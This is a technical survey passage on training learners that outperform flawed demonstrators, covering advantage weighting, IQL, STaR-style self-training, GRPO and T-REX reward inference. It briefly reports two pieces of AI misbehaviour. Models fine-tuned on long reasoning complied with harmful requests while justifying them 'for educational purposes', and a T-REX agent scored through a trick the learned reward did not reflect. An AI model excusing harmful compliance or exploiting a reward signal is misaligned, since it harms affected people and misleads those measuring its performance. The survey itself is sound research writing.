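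Weighting by observed returns, as MARWIL and AWR do, has the same weakness. At every λ, it makes the learner more likely to pull the risky lever than the safe one. At λ = 0.1, the learner pulls the risky lever 73% of the time and earns 0.61 on average, again less than the demonstrators earn. Weighting with a critic that has learned the true average returns, 0.5 for the risky lever and 0.9 for the safe one, would raise the learner's average to 0.89 at the same λ. CRR and IQL use a critic partly for this reason.

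### Wrong values and missing actions

A critic can introduce errors of its own. It learns an action's value from the reward that followed plus its own prediction for the next situation. If that prediction relies on an action that isn't in the data, the data can't correct it, and the error spreads back to earlier steps. Algorithms that choose the action with the highest predicted value then tend to pick actions whose value the critic overestimates. On the humanoid running task, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the fixed data scored 1, compared with 382 for plain cloning.

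Weighted cloning trains the learner only on recorded actions, which limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it. Wang, Novikov and colleagues observed that value estimates tended to become inflated, which made poor recorded actions look better relative to the learner's own. CRR therefore copied more of these poor actions as training went on, and the researchers warn that performance could eventually decline.

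The restriction to recorded actions also limits what weighting can fix. If the demonstrators never took an action, μ(a) is zero, and multiplying it by any weight still gives zero. Weighting also helps little when an action is rare. If the best action in the three-way example made up 0.1% of the recordings instead of 10%, training at λ = 0.25 would raise its probability to less than 2%. This is the most serious limit for a strong learner, because its advantage over the demonstrator may consist of actions that the demonstrator never takes. Training on the demonstrations would make those actions less likely, however good the weights were.

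### Joining parts of different trajectories

Sometimes the best route has to be pieced together from several recordings. Suppose a driver at the start can go to a junction or to a safe stop worth 0.3. From the junction, 10% of the recorded drivers reached a goal worth 1 and the rest got stuck. The demonstrators averaged 0.1 from the junction, so advantage weights based on that average favour the safe stop, even though a learner that knew which way to turn at the junction would get 1.

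When MARWIL and AWR learn from a fixed dataset, they value each action by what the demonstrators did next, so they improve on the demonstrators' policy only once. To find the better route, an algorithm has to account for possible improvement in the later choice and then revise the value of the earlier one.

IQL does this with an expectile, a kind of average that leans towards high values. The τ-expectile m of a set of values x minimises the average of

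|τ − 1(x < m)| × (x − m)²

where 1(x < m) is 1 if x is below m and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5 this is the ordinary average, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the highest value in the set. IQL then works in three steps:

1. For each situation, estimate a high expectile of the critic's values over the recorded actions.
2. Train the critic to predict the reward of an action plus the discounted expectile value of the next situation, averaged over the outcomes in the data.
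3. After repeating the first two steps many times, train the policy by advantage-weighted cloning.

At τ = 0.9, the junction's expectile is 0.5, so IQL ranks it above the safe stop, which has a value of 0.3. At τ = 0.7, which *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) describes as typical, the junction's expectile is only 0.21, and IQL still ranks the safe stop higher. But raising τ isn't a reliable fix. A high τ was one of five changes to IQL's settings that each lowered its total return by 14% to 17% in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023).

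Kostrikov and colleagues separate the first two steps because an expectile over everything that followed an action would treat a lucky outcome as a good decision. IQL instead takes the expectile over actions only and averages over outcomes. The critic never has to estimate the value of an action that isn't in the data.

Kostrikov and colleagues report that methods which improve the policy only once do well on simple walking tasks but very poorly on mazes where a simulated ant has to combine parts of several poor trajectories. Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe single-step methods as simple and stable but say their final performance is sometimes limited. They also prove that, under assumptions such as an environment without randomness, a multi-step method can end up with the same policy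 as a single-step one if it penalises unusual actions strongly enough. Taking more steps therefore helps only if the penalty is weak enough to let the policy keep changing.

*Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers* (2026) applies IQL to robots that learn from imperfect control programs. The last step again uses advantage weights, so the policy stays close to the recorded behaviour.

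### Cloning against offline reinforcement learning

In theoretical work by Kumar and colleagues, flawed data with rewards can be more useful for long tasks than expert data without them, provided the flawed data cover the situations that the best policy visits often. The bound for cautious offline reinforcement learning then grows with √H, while the bound for cloning expert data grows with H. If a task becomes four times as long, the first bound doubles and the second quadruples. The bound for filtered cloning still grows with H.

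They tested this on simulated robot-arm tasks using conservative Q-learning (CQL), a cautious form of offline reinforcement learning. The expert data came from a scripted program, and the flawed data came from failed attempts by a noisier version of that program. The datasets were the same size. The table shows success rates.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
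| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open, then grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, then grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, then grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The jump in the last column comes more from the data than from the algorithm, since tuned CQL did far worse on expert data. Failed attempts show the results of wrong actions, and rewards let the learner identify those attempts as failures. Behavioral cloning cannot use the rewards, so it would copy the failures.

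Kumar and colleagues also tested a reward-aware form of cloning on seven Atari games. This method estimates the value of the demonstrator's actions and improves the policy once. It did significantly worse than CQL on the same noisy data, even though they tuned it with trial games and reported results from its best settings. This fits their theory, in which several rounds of improvement beat one when the demonstrator is very poor.

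Offline reinforcement learning may also outperform cloning on nearly perfect data if only a few moments in a task are critical. For example, a robot can cross a wide room in many ways, but it has to line up exactly with a narrow doorway. In the open room, offline reinforcement learning can use rewards to quickly find a range of good-enough actions, while cloning still tries to copy the demonstrator's exact mix of actions.

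However, cloning beat tuned CQL in some comparisons. In a large maze with expert data, cloning succeeded 4.8% of the time and tuned CQL never did. On a door-opening task with human demonstrations, cloning scored 86.3% and tuned CQL scored 79.1%. Untuned CQL was often no better than cloning.

Other studies have favored cloning. Kumar and colleagues list several, led by Mandlekar, Brandfonbrener, Chen and Hahn, in which cloning, or filtered cloning on the top fraction of the data, beat offline reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also cite Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, who found cloning preferable when there is little opportunity to test candidate policies in the real environment. This would explain part of the disagreement, because offline reinforcement learning has more settings to get wrong, and a team that can't run trials may not notice its mistakes. Filtered cloning is sensible when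 the data include many complete successes, but it can't combine parts of failed attempts into a successful one.

### Weights without rewards

Many recordings contain no rewards. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) uses a model to predict the missing rewards, then runs CRR with its yes-or-no filter. Such a model can also learn from people's rankings, which a later section covers. Other methods skip rewards and estimate the quality of the demonstrations directly.

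A confidence score estimates how likely a recorded step is to be expert behaviour, and the learner uses it as a weight in the cloning loss. This requires either the scores themselves or at least a few recordings known to be good. With those recordings, a second network called a discriminator can learn to tell expert steps from the rest, and its output serves as the score. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, tested this on eight control tasks with mixed results. Compared with cloning only the expert recordings, discriminator weights raised success at putting a lid on a box from 54.8% to 64.8%, but lowered success at pushing two blocks into two zones from 34.4% to 26.0%. The block task has several valid solutions, and a score based on resemblance to the expert may penalise a good solution that the expert did not use.

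### Learning whom to trust

REALM, whose simulated annotators appeared in the first section, needs only to know who gave each label. Ghiasvand and colleagues give annotator i a reliability βᵢ between 0 and 1 and treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a blind guess among K options:

P(label y) = βᵢ p(y) + (1 − βᵢ)/K

Training adjusts the model and the reliabilities together so as to make the observed labels as likely as possible. Differentiating the logarithm of this expression shows how it works as a weight. It multiplies the usual correction by

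w = βᵢ p(y) / [βᵢ p(y) + (1 − βᵢ)/K]

which is the probability, according to the mixture, that the label wasn't a guess. Take a question with four options and a label to which the model gives a probability of 5%. If the label comes from an annotator with a reliability of 0.9, its weight is 0.64. If it comes from one with a reliability of 0.1, the weight is 0.02. Ordinary SFT would give both labels a weight of 1 and correct the model strongly either way.

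The simulated experiment used one good annotator and two bad ones. REALM scored 69.7% on the four-option test, compared with 61.4% for ordinary fine-tuning, and 76.5% on the two-option test, compared with 26.3%.

The second result is surprising because the wrong answer outnumbered the right one in the training labels, so trusting the two bad annotators would have explained the labels better than trusting the good one. The model's earlier knowledge probably led it to favour the good annotator, in which case the method depends on a learner that already knows something about the task. The reliability estimates on that test were poor in absolute terms, but their order was right. The good annotator received only 0.28, and the other two received almost zero.

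Ghiasvand and colleagues also used real labels from crowd workers, combining the workers who agreed most and least with the correct labels to create a wide range of quality. With one label per comment, REALM raised a mid-sized model's accuracy at identifying personal attacks in Wikipedia comments from 84.7% to 92.4%. Over three such datasets, it beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 points. Majority voting was sometimes worse than no correction, because unreliable workers could outvote reliable ones. On a fourth dataset, labelled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

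### Critiques in words

Yang, Wu and colleagues replace the single weight with a short written critique of each step. The critique describes how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good and how the movement should change. Their method works as follows:

1. A hand-written program reads features such as the distance to an object and produces a critique for every recorded step, good or bad.
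2. A small language model learns to predict the critique from the situation and the action.
3. A policy learns to copy the expert's actions. It also pays a penalty when its own action makes the expert's critique less likely than the expert's action did.

The language model thus learns from the flawed demonstrations how to tell good actions from bad ones, and the policy never copies those demonstrations directly. Compared with cloning the expert data alone, this raised success from 34.4% to 47.2% on the block-pushing task and from 54.8% to 80.4% on the box task. Reducing the critiques to a single reward gave 38.8% and 63.6% on the same tasks. Sorting them into fixed categories gave 40.4% and 82.0%, so on the box task the benefit came from the critiques' structure rather than their wording.

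The choice of policy network can matter more than the critiques. A diffusion policy, which represents several ways of acting, reached 83.6% on the block-pushing task by copying the expert data without critiques. Adding critiques raised this to 88.0%.

In another test, nobody told the learner which recordings came from the expert. Yang, Wu and colleagues kept only runs of consecutive steps that the critiques labeled good. On the box task, 33% of the steps kept by a loose filter came from the expert, compared with 87% for a strict filter. Plain cloning scored 50.0% with the loose filter and 84.7% with the strict one. Training that also used the critiques scored 71.3% and 94.0%. On a sweeping task with the strict filter, however, plain cloning scored higher, 94.7% against 88.0%.

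The hand-written program encodes a lot of knowledge about each task that the plain cloning baseline lacks. When OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the critiques for the box task instead, success fell to 55.2%, about the same as with randomly shuffled critiques. Using a larger language model in the second step raised success to 61.6%, so part of the drop came from the difficulty of learning such varied text. But o4-mini's advice about movement also matched the program's only 18.8% of the time.

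## What can a model learn from answers no better than its own?

If a learner and its demonstrator both solve 80% of a set of tasks, the formula from the first section predicts that the learner will still solve 80% after any amount of copying. A model that trains on its own answers is exactly as good as its demonstrator, so it learns nothing on average from copying all of them. It can improve by copying only the correct ones, which is a simple form of reinforcement learning, but only on problems it already solves some of the time.

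### Copying every answer

Suppose a chess model castles with probability 0.7 and moves a pawn with probability 0.3, and then trains on moves drawn from its own policy. Each castling move raises the raw score for castling by 0.3, and each pawn move lowers it by 0.7. The average change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

The same cancellation happens for whole answers. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in the model's weights that raises a quantity fastest. Since ∇ log π(y) equals ∇π(y) / π(y), the average update over answers y drawn from the model is

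Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, call this a fixed point.

The identity covers only the average update at the start of training. In a real sample, chance makes some answers more common than their probabilities imply, and repeated passes over the same sample make the model more likely to give those answers. A later section describes a model that got worse after SFT on its own answers. The cancellation also requires identical policies, so training a model on answers from a different model with the same score can still change it.

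The target also shifts if the model writes its answers at a different temperature or without its least likely tokens. Zhang, Bai and colleagues had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems under such settings, then trained them on the results without checking whether any program worked. Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and five other models gained 2.1 to 7.5 points. Without this training, changing only the temperature of Qwen3-30B-Instruct gave scores between 41.3% and 43.5%.

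Their explanation is that at some positions in a program only one token is right, while at others several continuations could work. Cutting off unlikely tokens during sampling teaches the model to avoid the wrong tokens, and a higher temperature preserves useful alternatives. In an extreme test, the sampling temperature was so high that about 62% of the answers contained no usable code, yet training on them still raised the score to 48.1%. The gain therefore can't come mainly from copying correct programs.

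### Keeping only the correct answers

Now suppose that castling is the right move and the chess model trains only on the games in which it castled. The average push on the score for castling becomes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, with nothing to cancel it. For whole answers, let R(y) be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The average update is then

Σ π(y) R(y) ∇ log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) R(y) = ∇ P(correct)

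so a small step in this direction raises the probability of a correct answer. This is filtered cloning, with the learner as its own demonstrator. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, prove that the update has the same direction as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, with a reward of 1 for valid answers and 0 for the rest.

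The match is exact only while the model is still the one that wrote the answers. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show what happens afterwards. Let π₀ be the model that wrote the answers, π the model in training and E₀ an average over answers from π₀. The expected reward of π is

J(π) = E₀[ R(y) π(y)/π₀(y) ] ≥ E₀[ R(y) log π(y) ] + constant

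The inequality follows from x ≥ 1 + log x, with x = π(y)/π₀(y). The right-hand side is the SFT objective on correct answers, so SFT raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The two sides are equal at x = 1, but SFT follows the reward less closely as the model moves further from π₀. For example, if training makes a correct answer ten times as likely, x is 10 but 1 + log x is only about 3.3.

### Sample, check, train, repeat

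An influential version for language models is STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, start from a model, a large set of problems with known answers and about ten examples of written reasoning. Each round works as follows:

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer for every problem.
2. A program keeps the attempts whose final answer is right.
3. For each failed problem, the model sees the right answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads to it. The program keeps the successes and deletes the hint.
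4. The original model trains on everything kept, and the result makes the next round of attempts.

GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, scored 72.5% on a test of everyday knowledge after this training. When trained on the answers alone, it scored 60.0%, and a model thirty times larger scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, the school maths problems from an earlier section, GPT-J scored only about 10% after this training.

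Zelikman and colleagues took the idea from expert iteration, an older method for games. An apprentice program imitates a slower, stronger expert, and the improved apprentice then helps form the next expert. STaR replaces the expert with a check against the known answer.

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) describes later methods that vary the loop. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), from 2023, collects correct solutions from already fine-tuned models and adds them to the training data. Researchers now also use the name for training only on a model's own checked answers. ReST alternates between sampling from the current model and training it on those samples with offline reinforcement learning. ReST-EM simplifies this to a few rounds of sampling, filtering by a yes-or-no check, and SFT. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats STaR, ReST and ReST-EM as cases of a single objective,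 SFT with each answer weighted by its reward.

The loop is still in use. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for robots and other physical tasks, the developers used RFT between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage generated four answers to each question, and they then trained a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on the answers that passed the checks.

Corrêa and colleagues applied the loop to 1,000 puzzles in each of three planning domains and kept the shortest valid plan for each puzzle. After five rounds, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved about three times as many puzzles as before in two domains and five times as many in the third. These were the same puzzles that supplied the training data, so part of the gain could be memorization. But the later models also found longer plans, up to about 35 steps in a block-stacking domain where the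 original model had mostly stopped at 20.

### Problems the model rarely solves

A model can learn only from correct answers it happens to produce. If it solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate per try | Chance of a correct answer in 64 tries | Average number of correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | almost 100% | 32 |
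| 10% | 99.9% | 6.4 |
| 1% | 47% | 0.64 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.06 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 |

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time needs about 300 tries for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. If its success rate is zero, more tries won't help.

As the last column shows, a problem the model solves half the time yields 50 times as many training answers as one it solves 1% of the time, so the training data is weighted towards problems the model can already solve. Chaudhry had a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model try 100 counting problems 192 times each. The third of the problems that were hard for the model yielded only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers, and five problems yielded none.

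STaR's hints were meant to fill this gap, but as described earlier, a model can get worse after training on correct answers it wrote while it could see a solution.

### What the rejected answers contain

Filtering also discards wrong answers, which the model could learn from. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, keeps them. The model writes several answers to a problem, and each answer's weight is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Right answers get positive weights and wrong ones negative weights, so training makes the wrong ones less likely. Right answers get more weight when they are rare: if only one answer in eight is right, it gets seven times the weight that each right answer would get if seven were right. When all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the weights are zero.

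Chaudhry compared GRPO with RFT on the counting problems, using the same model and the same checker. The curated set contained the 73 problems that the model had solved in some but not all of eight tries. The table shows accuracy on 300 new problems.

| Training | Easy problems | Mixed problems | Curated problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.3% | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| RFT, one round | 65.9% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
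| RFT, three rounds | – | – | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 74.3% | 78.8% | 77.8% |

A single round of RFT hardly changed the model's accuracy, while GRPO added 7 to 11.5 points. Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems, where the untrained model scored 29.0%, the RFT models between 23% and 30%, and the GRPO models between 41% and 58%. Three rounds of RFT, each with new samples, closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap on the curated problems, though running the test on another machine could shift scores by up to 2.3 points.

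The negative weights may not have caused the rest of the gap, because GRPO also drew new answers 300 times, used a larger learning rate and emphasized hard problems more. Chaudhry suggests that limiting the number of answers kept per problem might have helped RFT. The experiment covers one small model and one artificial task, and other comparisons found a smaller gap. Chaudhry cites Xiong and colleagues, who found in 2025 that training only on correct answers was competitive with GRPO when the model drew fresh answers at every iteration to problems from a pool of about 860,000.

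Neither method expanded the set of problems the model could solve, at least on this task. Given 64 tries at each of 100 test problems, the untrained model solved 98% at least once, and no trained model did better. GRPO mostly made the model reliable on problems it had already solved occasionally. Training only on successes can reduce the number of problems a model solves in many tries, because it concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. In another 2025 study that Chaudhry describes, Zhu and colleagues tested the two halves of the reward signal separately. Reinforcing only correct answers improved first-try success but lowered success over many tries, while penalising only wrong answers often matched GRPO.

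If SFT penalises a wrong answer by giving it a weight of −1, that answer's term in the loss becomes + log π(y), which falls without limit as the answer's probability approaches zero. Training can then keep lowering the loss by destroying the model's ability to write anything like that answer. In *RIFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace this term with a stable one and train on all of a model's own answers, weighted by reward. They report better mathematics scores than RFT for several base models.

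*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that a model learns much more from near misses than from random errors. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports that even imitating incorrect reasoning can improve a model's performance on unfamiliar kinds of task, perhaps because an attempt with a wrong final answer may contain many sound steps.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Checking the final answer tests the reasoning only if bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer. Zelikman and colleagues assume that reasoning that reaches a right answer is better on average. But their knowledge test has five options per question, so a model that knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest will get 44% right, and about a third of the answers that pass the check will be lucky guesses.

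Filtering keeps these lucky successes, as it did in the earlier example of the two levers. Qin and Springenberg use a similar pair. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time and the right one always does, much like a sloppy method and a sound one. A model that starts by pulling each equally often averages 0.75. After the failures are filtered out, a third of the remaining pulls are of the left lever, so a model that copies them exactly averages 0.83, which is better than before but below the maximum of 1.

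The proposed remedy, importance-weighted SFT, multiplies each correct answer's term in the loss by q(y)/π₀(y), where q is a recent version of the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. Answers that have become more likely since the start of training therefore get more weight. If the weights take full effect, the odds in favour of the right lever go from 2:1 to 4:1, then 8:1, and the reward approaches 1. Repeated rounds of sampling and filtering would give the same sequence, so weighting in effect does the same thing as fresh sampling without generating new answers.

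The same process can amplify a chance difference in how often equally good answers appear. If two such answers appear 52 and 48 times in the data, full weighting multiplies the odds of the first over the second by 52/48 each round, and after 30 rounds the first is 11 times as likely. Qin and Springenberg warn of such collapse and limit the size of the weights.

A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition when trained with importance weights and 56.7% with plain SFT on the same 1,000 examples, a difference of three questions out of 30. A different model had written the examples, so this didn't test whether a model can learn from its own answers. Later results are weaker. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 31.9 with the weights and 30.3 with plain SFT in one setting, but the weights led to lower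 scores than plain SFT in some others. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the paper's own method scored higher than importance weighting.

A better checker keeps more wrong answers out of the training data. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) measures how much the checker's precision matters when a model learns from its own programs. If 80% of the accepted programs are correct, training on them gives about 80% of the gain from training on only correct ones. In the paper's main study, which tested 25 new tasks, a lenient checker eliminated the gain.

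For many tasks, no program can check the answer. The developers of Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 had a language model reject illogical or shortcut reasoning, and they favoured questions on which the four attempts agreed. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee (2026) has a model judge each of its own answers several times and train on those it accepts, without using any known answers. This improved models of several sizes in mathematics, science and programming. But agreement and self-judgement, like voting, can miss a mistake that the model makes consistently. Corrêa and colleagues add that a biased check can do more harm with each round, because each new model learns from answers selected with that bias.

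### Checked solutions and stronger models

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how much unchecked solutions harm a capable model. It compares versions of Qwen3-14B trained on different sets of solutions to about 20,000 mathematics problems. People wrote one set, which was of mixed quality, with short solutions that sometimes skipped steps. The larger Qwen3-32B wrote the other sets, and a program confirmed every final answer in them.

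| Solutions used for training | MATH-500 | Programming | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Human, mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Checked, without long reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Checked, with long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |

The human solutions made the model worse on all four tests, including mathematics, and nearly halved its programming score. The people who wrote them could presumably solve the problems, so the harm came from what they wrote down rather than from a lack of knowledge.

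Besides differing in quality, the checked solutions came from a model related to the student, so their style may be easier for it to learn. That can't be the whole explanation, because InternLM2.5-20B, which belongs to a different family, fell from 17.6% to 3.9% in programming after training on the human solutions but scored 17.9% after training on the checked ones without long reasoning.

Larger models benefited more from good solutions. Ren and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models on the checked solutions with long reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, the middle two improved less, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse, even in mathematics. This smallest model kept writing very long answers, which suggests that it copied the length of the reasoning more than the method.

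The length of training mattered too. The 14-billion-parameter model's scores outside mathematics often fell at first and recovered only over several passes through the data, so a temporary dip could look like lasting damage in a short experiment. With the human solutions, scores recovered little or not at all. Models trained on long reasoning also complied with harmful requests more often, after generating justifications such as "for educational purposes".

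Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO on the same problems, and SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. Chaudhry found that GRPO did better on the counting task, where both methods learned from the same model's attempts. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, SFT copied a larger model's checked solutions, while GRPO had only the student's own attempts and their scores.

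## Can ranked poor demonstrations lead beyond the best of them?

Filtering, weighting and checking all need a score for each attempt. Often nobody can supply one, but a person can still tell which of two attempts is better. A program can infer a reward from such rankings, and a learner can then train on that reward instead of copying the demonstrations. In video games, some learners trained this way have scored far higher than the best demonstration, but others have scored zero, because many different rewards can fit the same ranking.

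### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. It usually assumes the demonstrator acts almost optimally, so it looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are near-optimal. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy on that reward.

If the demonstrator is poor, inferring a reward that makes the demonstrations optimal builds the demonstrator's faults into the goal. In a game where the aim is to collect coins and avoid pits, a mediocre player might collect three coins and fall once, although ten coins and no falls were possible. If every coin has the same positive value, this performance is optimal only if the fall was worth at least seven coins. A reward of zero for everything also makes it optimal, but it makes every other performance optimal too. Neither reward gives a learner a reason to play better.

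An early algorithm by Abbeel and Ng has a similar limit. It describes behaviour by features, such as coins and falls, and finds a policy whose average features match the expert's. If the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, the learner's return must also match the expert's. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that the learner's performance therefore stays close to the expert's even when the expert performs badly.

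Their own algorithm treats the problem as a game against an opponent. The learner chooses a policy ψ, and the opponent chooses the feature weights w that make the learner look worst next to the expert E. The value of this game is

v* = max over ψ, min over w, of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ(E)]

where μ is the average total of each feature. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1. With enough demonstrations and computation, the learner's return is at least the expert's plus v*, minus a small error, and v* is never below zero.

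Suppose the learner could collect five coins without falling, while the expert collects three and falls once. The learner has two more coins and one fewer fall, so its lead is at least 1 however the opponent divides the weight between coins and falls. But this works only because the designer has specified that coins are good and falls are bad. A designer who is unsure can include every feature twice, once with each sign. The opponent can then penalise any departure from the expert, so v* drops to zero and the learner goes back to imitating the expert.

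Syed and Schapire tested the algorithm in a driving simulator. One expert drove slowly, tried to hit other cars and leave the road, and collided 2.23 times per second. The learner drove at medium speed, stayed on the road and hit nothing. It drove the same way without an expert to watch, so the improvement came from the designer's knowledge, not the demonstrations.

### From a ranking to a reward

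T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation) gets the missing information from a ranking of the demonstrations. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, look for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, even if it doesn't rate any of them highly.

Suppose someone ranks three recordings of the coin game. The worst has one coin and three falls, the middle one has two of each, and the best has three coins and one fall. A reward of "coins minus falls" gives them returns of −2, 0 and 2, which matches the ranking. A learner trained on this reward would try to collect all ten coins and avoid every pit, although no recording comes close to that.

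T-REX works as follows:

1. Pick two ranked trajectories at random and cut a stretch of equal length from each.
2. Have a neural network predict a reward for every state in both stretches, and add up each stretch's predictions.
3. Adjust the network so that the stretch from the better trajectory gets the higher total.
4. After many such comparisons, train a policy by reinforcement learning on the network's predicted rewards.

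Write R̂(τ) for the predicted total of a stretch τ. The loss for a pair in which τⱼ comes from the better trajectory is

loss = − log [ exp R̂(τⱼ) / (exp R̂(τᵢ) + exp R̂(τⱼ)) ]

The fraction is the predicted probability that τⱼ is the better stretch. If the totals are 2 for the better stretch and 0 for the worse, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the totals are reversed, the loss is 2.13. The next section covers a related way language models can learn from pairs of answers.

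Cutting the trajectories into stretches provides more training examples. Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, but for most games Brown and colleagues drew 6,000 pairs of stretches from them, with each stretch 50 to 100 observations long. Some labels will be wrong, because a poor demonstration can contain a good stretch. To reduce this problem, they never start the stretch from the better demonstration earlier than the one from the worse demonstration. Otherwise, the network might learn to score the opening of a good demonstration above the later stages of a bad one.

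The network takes only the situations as input, not the demonstrator's actions, so T-REX could in principle learn from video alone. For the Atari games, the researchers hid the score and the number of lives so that the network couldn't read them off the screen.

### Far above the best demonstration, or at zero

The demonstrations for eight Atari games came from a reinforcement learning agent at 12 early points in its training. In the main test, the researchers ranked them by their true scores. In a second test, online workers watched pairs of recordings and picked the better one. The table shows results from both tests. Each result is the average score from the best of three training runs, which somewhat overstates how well the method typically does.

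| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of human ranking | T-REX, human ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63.0% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88.1% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 79.6% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80.4% | 655 |
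| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 84.7% | 1,005 |

Given the true ranking of the demonstrations, T-REX beat the best one in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. A form of behavioural cloning that infers the missing actions scored below the average demonstration in every game.

Hero was the exception, because T-REX never scored a point there, while even the cloned policy scored 2,167. The player has to find a way through a maze, blow up walls, rescue people and fight enemies. Brown and colleagues attribute the failure to the game's complexity and a learned reward that extrapolated poorly.

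T-REX's largest gain, in Q*bert, is also its least convincing. The learner found that it could score repeatedly by luring an enemy, Coily, off the edge of the board, a trick that none of the demonstrations contained. But the learned reward correlated poorly with the true score, so the result doesn't show that T-REX had inferred what the game rewards.

On simulated walking tasks, the learned reward sometimes preserved the demonstrator's way of moving. The worst recordings of a running robot, HalfCheetah, showed it crawling. T-REX produced a faster crawl that covered 46.9 units of distance, compared with 12.5 in the best of those recordings and 199 for an agent trained on the true reward. On a one-legged hopper, T-REX started from similarly poor recordings and covered 15.1 units, close to the best achievable distance of 15.9. On a four-legged robot, Ant, it did worse than its best demonstration,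 covering only 7.3 units when that demonstration covered 54.6.

The demonstrations in these tests were mostly poor, which leaves more room to beat them. With recordings from human novices, T-REX beat the best novice in three of five games. It scored 20,000 in Video Pinball, compared with the best novice's 4,210, but zero in Montezuma's Revenge, another maze game, where the best novice scored 2,600. An earlier method by Ibarz and colleagues, which combined demonstrations with about 3,400 comparisons, beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games. The two results aren't fairly comparable, because the earlier method's demonstrations were on average 38 times better than those for T-REX.

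### How accurate must the ranking be?

Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring recordings in the hopper's ranking and found that T-REX still worked well with up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. The human rankings had more errors than that in most games. The researchers collected six judgements per pair, used the most common answer and dropped ties and unsure verdicts. The remaining labels were right for 63% to 88% of pairs in seven games and for 58.6% in Enduro.

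T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Label accuracy alone doesn't explain which five. T-REX did well in Beam Rider with 63% of the labels right, but fell below the best demonstration in Pong with almost 80% right. In Enduro, the errors reduced its score from 587 to almost nothing.

In one test, the researchers used no judge and ranked the agent's recordings by date, assuming that later ones were better. On HalfCheetah and the hopper, T-REX again covered more distance than the best demonstration. A learner could therefore benefit from watching a novice, as long as the novice is improving.

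### Making a ranking out of noise

D-REX, short for disturbance-based reward extrapolation, needs neither a judge nor a series of improving recordings. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, produce the ranking by making a copy of the demonstrator worse on purpose:

1. Clone the demonstrator.
2. Run the clone with different amounts of noise. At a noise level of 0.25, for example, it takes a random action a quarter of the time.
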